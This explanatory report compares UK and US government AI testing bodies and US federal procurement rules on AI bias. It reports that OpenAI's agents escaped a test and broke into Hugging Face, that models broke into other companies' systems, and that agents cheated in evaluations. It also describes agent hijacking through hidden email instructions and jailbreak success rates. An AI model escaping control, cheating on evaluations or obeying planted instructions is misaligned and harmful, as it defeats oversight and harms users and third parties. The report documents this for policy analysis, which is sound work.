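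Kyle also argued that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". The letter contains no evidence of what the public expected.

### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that a pared-back institute could leave a wide range of harms to people and society unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether the government had another plan for them. Kyle's letter partly answers this by naming programmes on bias, but it doesn't mention privacy or psychological harm, both of which were in the 2023 remit. The letter is also dated, because Kyle was describing a department that AISI belonged to at the time, and AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office.

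Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Attackers may break into these models or extract sensitive data from their training. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted the evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

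The British government has a reasonable answer to concerns about defence. Kyle described the laboratory's role as helping to assess dangerous scientific capabilities, which is very different from approving products for the armed forces. DSIT had said from the start that the institute would not declare any AI system safe. A defence buyer might still mistake a mild report from AISI for approval.

Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to answer. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute evaluates. A separate government unit arranged the partnership, and there is no sign that it affected any test. The institute has since expanded its own research collaboration with Google DeepMind, according to its website. More fundamentally, the institute needs a company's permission to test its next model, even if it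 has published an embarrassing finding about the last one.

### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, went further, saying its focus "from the start has been on security". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the renaming "a significant shift in the institute's mission" and predicted that the institute would devote itself to countering cyber threats.

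Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the founding plan, which included societal impacts as one of its four areas. It describes the staff's work more accurately, since the institute focused much of its early effort on hacking, biology and chemistry, and weak safeguards. But the institute's first published findings, in February 2024, included biased outputs from AI models.

The UK went on to fund a broader range of research than Infosecurity Magazine had predicted. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first grants under the new name, worth up to £200,000 each. Applicants could propose ways to protect critical industries, prevent misuse, or keep highly capable systems under human oversight and control. In the summer of 2025 the institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, for research on alignment (making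 AI systems behave as people intend).

The institute's research agenda, published in May 2025, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and crime, as the new name would suggest. It also includes "human influence", meaning how models can persuade or manipulate people, and "societal resilience", which concerns what happens as AI spreads through society, but it has no heading for discrimination.

By October 2026 the institute's website featured work on subjects as different as hacking and persuasion. In a comparison of open and closed models on hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Kyle had asked for this kind of testing. The work on persuasion was a set of large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people.

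Persuasion can be a security matter, for example if a hostile state uses a model to influence voters. In 2023 DSIT listed it under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts. The institute's work on emotional reliance is harder to connect to security, because relying on AI for emotional support need not involve a crime or an attack. In a survey included in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, about a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year.

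Much of the old "societal impacts" area therefore survived. Kyle's assurance holds up fairly well for weapons, hacking, loss of control and persuasion, but poorly for bias, which had been a stated priority but no longer had its own heading. The institute may have been doing so little work on bias by February 2025 that few researchers noticed the difference. If so, Kyle's statement would be more accurate, but the government would have let part of the 2023 remit lapse before saying so.

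AISI's mission statement would allow it to test for discrimination again if a minister asked it to. In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Its mission is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is not limited to security risks.

AISI's directors have lately been more concerned with human control of AI. They set out their worries to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times reported that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

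### An institute without legal powers

DSIT said in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information voluntarily. In October 2026 the institute still had no legal right to test models and relied on companies' cooperation. That month, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering of developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models.

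AISI's lack of powers affects every subject, including those at the centre of its remit. If it found that an unreleased model gave excellent advice on nerve agents, it could warn the developer and tell ministers, but it could not stop the release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. That was a request, whereas the EU's AI Office can order a developer not to release a system, at least in the EU market.

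This also limits how much the loss of bias testing matters. Under the 2023 remit, AISI could have found the salary gap before release and told the developer, but the developer could still have released the model unchanged.

### The missing frontier AI bill

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Kyle said later that year that the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By October 2026 ministers had not introduced a separate bill for frontier AI.

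Pressure for legislation grew after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

Narayan was publicly unenthusiastic about legislation. The minister said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers,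 a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would cover only models trained in Britain, and the frontier models that British people use come from abroad.

Ministers have instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October 2026 they said they were considering how the bill could deal with AI, including loss of control, and a week later they tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and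 prevent repeats. More detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, and ministers would consult industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same amendment much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and sanction them if they refuse. On this reading, a developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith complains that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, and worries that companies might keep their best models out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

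The two accounts are compatible, since a government may want broad powers for a limited purpose. If Smith is right about the wording, the amendment would give Britain its first compulsory powers over frontier developers. Those powers would still do little about the salary gap, because the bill is about keeping essential services running, and a model that gives women worse pay advice does not disrupt those services.

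The government has dealt with several social harms through rules on particular products and uses. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech given on 12 October, said that the government's responsibility began with protecting people from "new social harms". The examples were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s, neither of which depends on AISI testing a model.

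Narayan also said that AISI would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". Burnham wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact when Britain chairs it in 2027, and has named control, transparency and independent verification among its principles. If AISI drafts the technical part, it will draw on years of tests for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but very little recent work on discrimination.

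## The United States: national-security testing by CAISI

In June 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its testing body, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Like Britain's AISI, it would continue testing models for weapons and hacking risks. Lutnick also told it to track international competition and resist foreign regulation, neither of which Kyle had asked of AISI.

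### From safety institute to CAISI

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. He gave no example. The complaint is hard to match to the old institute's work, because companies had shared their models with it voluntarily. Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

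- help to write guidelines on securing AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- compare American and adversaries' AI systems, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, hidden "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
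- coordinate testing with other agencies, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick told CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for other risks, provided they concern national security.

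The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the institute's old name. The statement does not mention discrimination, privacy or loss of control. Under Biden's order, testers had looked for discriminatory outputs, among other flaws, and the order had named evasion of human control as one mark of a dangerous model. CAISI's staff have not dropped the subject of loss of control entirely. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, was CAISI's head of AI safety. CAISI's research blog has also discussed cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

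Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a smaller change: CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate systems' safety and vulnerabilities. The amount of testing since then supports Nextgov/FCW's description. Carvao's worry about public accountability looked better founded a year later, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

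The White House added to CAISI's work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* counts seventeen tasks for CAISI under the plan. One was to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan also addressed bias in American models, mainly as a matter for government purchasing.

### The case for this scope

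The best argument for Lutnick's list is that evaluators can settle questions about hacking by experiment. They can give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether it breaks in, and the result doesn't depend on their politics. People disagree much more about whether a model's answer is fair. A testing body whose political leadership may change every four years could last longer if it measures things that both parties fear. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours the Trump administration, recommends that Congress give CAISI more money and protect its mission from changes of government.

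But experiments can demonstrate the salary gap too. It falls outside CAISI's scope because it is not a threat to national security.

Supporters also see an advantage in an agency that measures models without regulating them. A company has less to lose by showing an unreleased model to evaluators who can't block its release. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home for "evaluation and measurement science" and for bringing companies together voluntarily (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). He also argued that the federal government should lead on frontier testing because national security is at stake. But as Transformer points out, neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

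The third argument is about competition. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, told the White House in a letter that CAISI's published work helps American developers and researchers and warns businesses about flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This is probably true, but it means CAISI has to measure American and Chinese models impartially while also helping American companies win, and those two jobs can conflict.

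CAISI's small budget is a more practical reason for a short list. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### How the testing works

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to do research with the developers. Officials from elsewhere in government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's 2025 list had given CAISI only unclassified evaluations.

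Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. This lets evaluators measure what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals, which they cannot learn when the model refuses to write an attack.

By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many covered each subject, such as hacking or biology.

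OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. The original agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI later renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying in May that the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

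CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is the clearest public example of CAISI's methods. In one hacking test, the evaluators gave each model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could on each flaw. They counted how many of 16 signs of success the model achieved, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved 57% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%.

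For that test, CAISI used American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, though the models could still refuse on their own. It turned these safeguards back on for separate tests of how easily someone could misuse the versions sold to the public. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step.

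Companies take part voluntarily and decide for themselves what to change afterwards. Transformer noted that the system cards (developers' reports on their own tests) for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them in confidence.

CAISI's tests are voluntary, but the Commerce Department has other powers over the same companies. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, "effectively creating a licensing regime", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the controls in effect took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. CAISI seems to have tested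 the technology days before the withdrawal, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. A company may still hesitate to refuse a voluntary test from a department that can impose such controls.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every set. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

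Two other tests were about security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent abandons its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also did much worse than the American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards.

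| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Answers in English that agreed with misleading Chinese state narratives | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Answers in Chinese that did so | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, across its tests, CAISI found DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. In another evaluation that December, CAISI refined the measure by asking models a larger set of questions and calculating a "CCP alignment score", which NIST (2025) defines as the average percentage of party talking points a model agrees with.

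This test looks for bias in what a model tells people. As in the salary study, researchers choose the questions, collect the answers and look for a slant. CAISI could justify the test under its task of finding "malign foreign influence", since a foreign government might use a popular model to spread its version of events. Biased answers can fall within CAISI's scope if a foreign state may benefit from them, but a bias against women in an American model would not obviously benefit a foreign state, however many people it affects.

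Lutnick used the results to advertise American products, saying in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements can still be sound, and CAISI has since reported improvements in Chinese models. It rated GLM-5.2 as probably better protected against hijacking than other open models, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's report on that model has sections on general capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on state narratives, so CAISI's published tests don't regularly cover even this kind of content bias.

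### Order 14409 and the secret hacking tests

In June 2026 the White House gave the leading role in frontier testing to other agencies. Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June, and its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following arrangement:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
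2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

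Trump's order states that nothing in this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consultative role.

The order covers less than CAISI's list. Under the order's wording, a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, by which it means protection against threats such as cyber attacks. It also warns that the voluntary arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

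A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the pause came amid growing fear that advanced models could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

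CAISI did pause publication, though perhaps not completely. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but the report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, a month after the pause began. It was still the newest item on CAISI's web page in late November. The officials may have been more willing to let CAISI publish findings about a Chinese model than about American ones.

The White House completed the voluntary framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. An official told Reuters that the framework consisted of tests of hacking ability, but did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day the White House discussed the framework with companies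 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News asked in September.

Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that were secret and voluntary.

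CAISI was losing its independence from the White House. The administration had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry, while others thought CAISI might gain influence and money.

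CAISI was renamed after Trump decided in September to call AI "Super Intelligence". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that decision along with a voluntary safety pact between the White House and leading companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

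### What outsiders can still compare

The government has good reason to classify its hacking tests. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models to pass them, and criminals might learn from them. But publishing a list of the subjects tested would reveal very little. The EU keeps most of its signatories' Model Reports confidential, while its public Code lists the risks a company must consider.

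Outsiders can make part of the comparison from public American documents. CAISI's tasks include work on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and Trump's order is about hacking. Neither mentions discrimination, so the unpublished framework is very unlikely to require a test for the salary gap. It is much harder to tell whether the framework covers models that escape their operators' control. The order does not require this, but the companies' disclosures in July gave officials an obvious reason to add it. Without CAISI's reports, outsiders also can't tell whether it gives biology as much attention as hacking.

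The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities independently assess the evaluation standards. The benchmark could then remain classified without others having to rely solely on the NSA's judgement.

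That proposal would help Americans more than foreign governments. When Axios asked in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner with early access to models. EU officials who want to know whether the American tests cover loss of control, as the Code does, would have to ask the White House or one of the companies involved.

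## The United States: the "unbiased AI" rules for government purchases

In CAISI's published work, the only test for slanted answers concerned Chinese state narratives. The federal government addresses other kinds of slant through its purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Trump signed executive order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). ("Woke" is a disparaging word for left-wing views on race and gender.) Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

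Trump and the White House budget office present these rules as a way to make the government's own AI trustworthy. Neither describes biased models as a frontier safety risk, and the rules cover any language model an agency buys, however weak. The rules are still relevant to a comparison of safety frameworks because some of the sellers also develop frontier models, and the federal government uses the rules to ask them how they test for bias. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code consider discrimination and hacking in a single process.

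### Trump's argument

Trump's case is that a model becomes unreliable when its developer builds a social agenda into it. Americans will use AI to learn skills and find information, so they need accurate answers, and an agenda can distort them. Trump singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual name for programmes meant to help under-represented groups, and defined it broadly. In AI, it includes:

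- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent people by race or sex
- building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex.

The order gives three examples without naming the models. One image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, Vikings and the American founders. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images of people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

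The image generator example supports Trump's argument well. Someone who asks for a picture of the founders and gets invented people has received a false answer, and may not know that the developer's training caused it. The refusal to celebrate white people is unequal treatment rather than a false statement, and a tester could find it with the salary study's method, by changing only the race in the request. The answer about misgendering is a poor moral judgment, which historical accuracy or scientific inquiry couldn't correct. Three anecdotes can't show how common such faults are, though Trump wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI".

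Trump applied the argument only to government purchases. He wrote in the order that the government should be slow to regulate how commercially sold models work, but that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Refusing to buy such models is much easier to justify than banning them, since a buyer doesn't have to prove that a product is dangerous before turning it down.

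### The two principles

Truth-seeking means a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into models, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

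The exception for prompted and accessible judgments is large. An official may still ask a model for a one-sided speech, and a developer may apparently keep a political outlook in its model if users can easily see it. Trump also instructed the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

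The two principles can conflict. An answer that human emissions are warming the planet is truthful, but a user who rejects that finding may call the answer partisan. The order has no rule for settling such a dispute.

It is also unclear how the order applies to biased salary advice. The order lists discrimination by sex as part of DEI, so, read literally, the neutrality principle could prohibit a model from suggesting lower pay for women. But a developer hardly "manipulates" answers by failing to notice a pattern in them, and few people would blame this pattern on diversity programmes. A vendor might also defend the lower figures as truthful because women earn less on average. The vendor would be confusing what women earn with what a particular woman should ask for, but an agency could not refute the defence by quoting the order.

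### The federal risk framework

The Action Plan extended the same campaign to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which companies use to manage their own models. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include safety, security, privacy, and fairness "with their harmful biases managed". It also warns that AI without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities.

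The White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. NIST acknowledges the instruction on its website and says a revised version is in progress, but it has kept the 2023 text online.

The effect on NIST's guidance depends largely on how the agency reads "references to" DEI. The advice on managing harmful bias could remain almost intact if NIST deletes only a few words. But if it removes fairness from the characteristics of trustworthy AI, an American company that wants federal guidance on the salary gap will lose its most obvious source.

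### What an agency must ask of a vendor

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the two principles into a procedure on 11 December 2025. The procedure is in memo M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). An agency that wants to buy a language model now works through these steps:

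1. It checks whether the memo applies. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. Agencies need not apply it to models under a free, open-source licence, but should check those models before use. AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration is also exempt.
2. It puts compliance with the two principles into the request for bids as a contractual requirement.
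3. It asks the vendor for the minimum disclosures: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test results), guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.
4. It decides whether the planned use calls for enhanced disclosures. A chatbot for the public might, for example.
5. It judges from this information whether the model complies.
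6. It makes the relevant disclosures material to eligibility and payment, so that it can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Under Trump's order, if an agency ends a contract because the vendor still does not comply after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the decommissioning costs. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

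The enhanced disclosures can include:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and system prompts on handling incomplete or contradictory information
- the kinds of output that filters block
- red-teaming for bias, and the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- any training that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- any changes that the vendor made to comply with rules from a government other than the US federal government
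- tools that let the agency adjust the model, compare its outputs or trace its sources
- any changes that a reseller has made to the developer's model.

A vendor that had altered its model to comply with the EU's AI Act might therefore have to disclose the change to a US agency. But agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding sensitive technical data, including model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run).

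An agency can meet the minimum disclosure requirements without seeing any measurement of bias, because a model card may include the results of bias tests but does not have to. Vought also sets no score that a model must reach, so two agencies could look at the same evidence and come to opposite conclusions. He recognises that the relevance of each principle depends on the product. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, he expects truth-seeking to be more relevant than neutrality.

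Vought's memo repeats Trump's two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Trump's order remains in force, so the omission may have no legal effect. The memo does not govern agencies' work on general standards and methods for evaluating or red-teaming AI, which is the kind of work CAISI does. This keeps the purchasing rules separate from the government's frontier testing.

Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that Trump's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so agencies must still apply the two principles to the same models.

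### How the Energy Department applies the memo

On 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers how to apply the memo. The department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is much stricter than the memo.

Before asking for bids, an office in the department must assess the effects of the AI it wants to buy, including effects on civil rights and privacy. If the AI would be a main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to employment or credit, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing before the department awards the contract. Bidders must submit a plan to test for bias and reduce it.

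The department also wrote a standard contract clause, which also applies to every subcontractor. A vendor that accepts it promises that, by default, its model will not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Trump's order forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, whereas this promise covers unintended slant too. The wording is so broad that, read literally, it would protect the view that the Earth is flat, although the truth-seeking part of the same clause requires factual answers.

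The vendor must test the model periodically for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using pairs of prompts where feasible, and confirm at least once a year that it still complies. If the government finds a material failure, it can notify the vendor in writing and set a period for correcting it. After that it can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, record the failure in evaluations that count against the vendor in later bids, or end the contract.

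The word "demographic", which does not appear in Trump's principles or Vought's procedure, makes a considerable difference. The salary study tested for demographic bias, so if the Energy Department bought a model to advise job applicants, the vendor's own tests should find the gap. The vendor could still dispute whether it had to correct the gap, because the duty to correct bias covers only bias "inconsistent with this clause", and the promise of neutrality mentions politics and viewpoints but not sex. The department's best reply would be that this part of the clause is headed "Ideological Neutrality and Non-Discrimination".

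The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories. The department found it too complex to apply the policy to basic and applied research, and promised further guidance.

### Softer terms at the GSA, templates at the Pentagon

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, moved in the opposite direction from the Energy Department. Its first draft clause, in March 2026, named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft would have let the government suspend a system until the vendor resolved any problems to the government's satisfaction, and could have made a contractor that lost its contract over the principles pay decommissioning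 costs.

The GSA published a second draft of its proposed AI clause in June. The draft's new title referred to safeguarding data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious complaints, and the unbiased AI principles were among the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

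In the version that took effect on 19 October, the GSA removed most mentions of the principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factually and objectively. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, also notes that the government kept its powers to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that makes its model's output materially more biased. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

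The day after the GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, who oversees contracting policy, said compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the context and risk of a purchase.

| Text | What it requires on neutrality | Would an unintended slant breach it? |
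|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and memo M-26-04 | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogmas, and no intentional partisan judgments that users can't readily see | Probably not, unless it made answers untruthful |
| Energy Department clause | No systematic favour or disfavour towards any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Yes, if it were systematic |
| GSA clause of October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | Not in itself, but the government may test for it and suspend the model |

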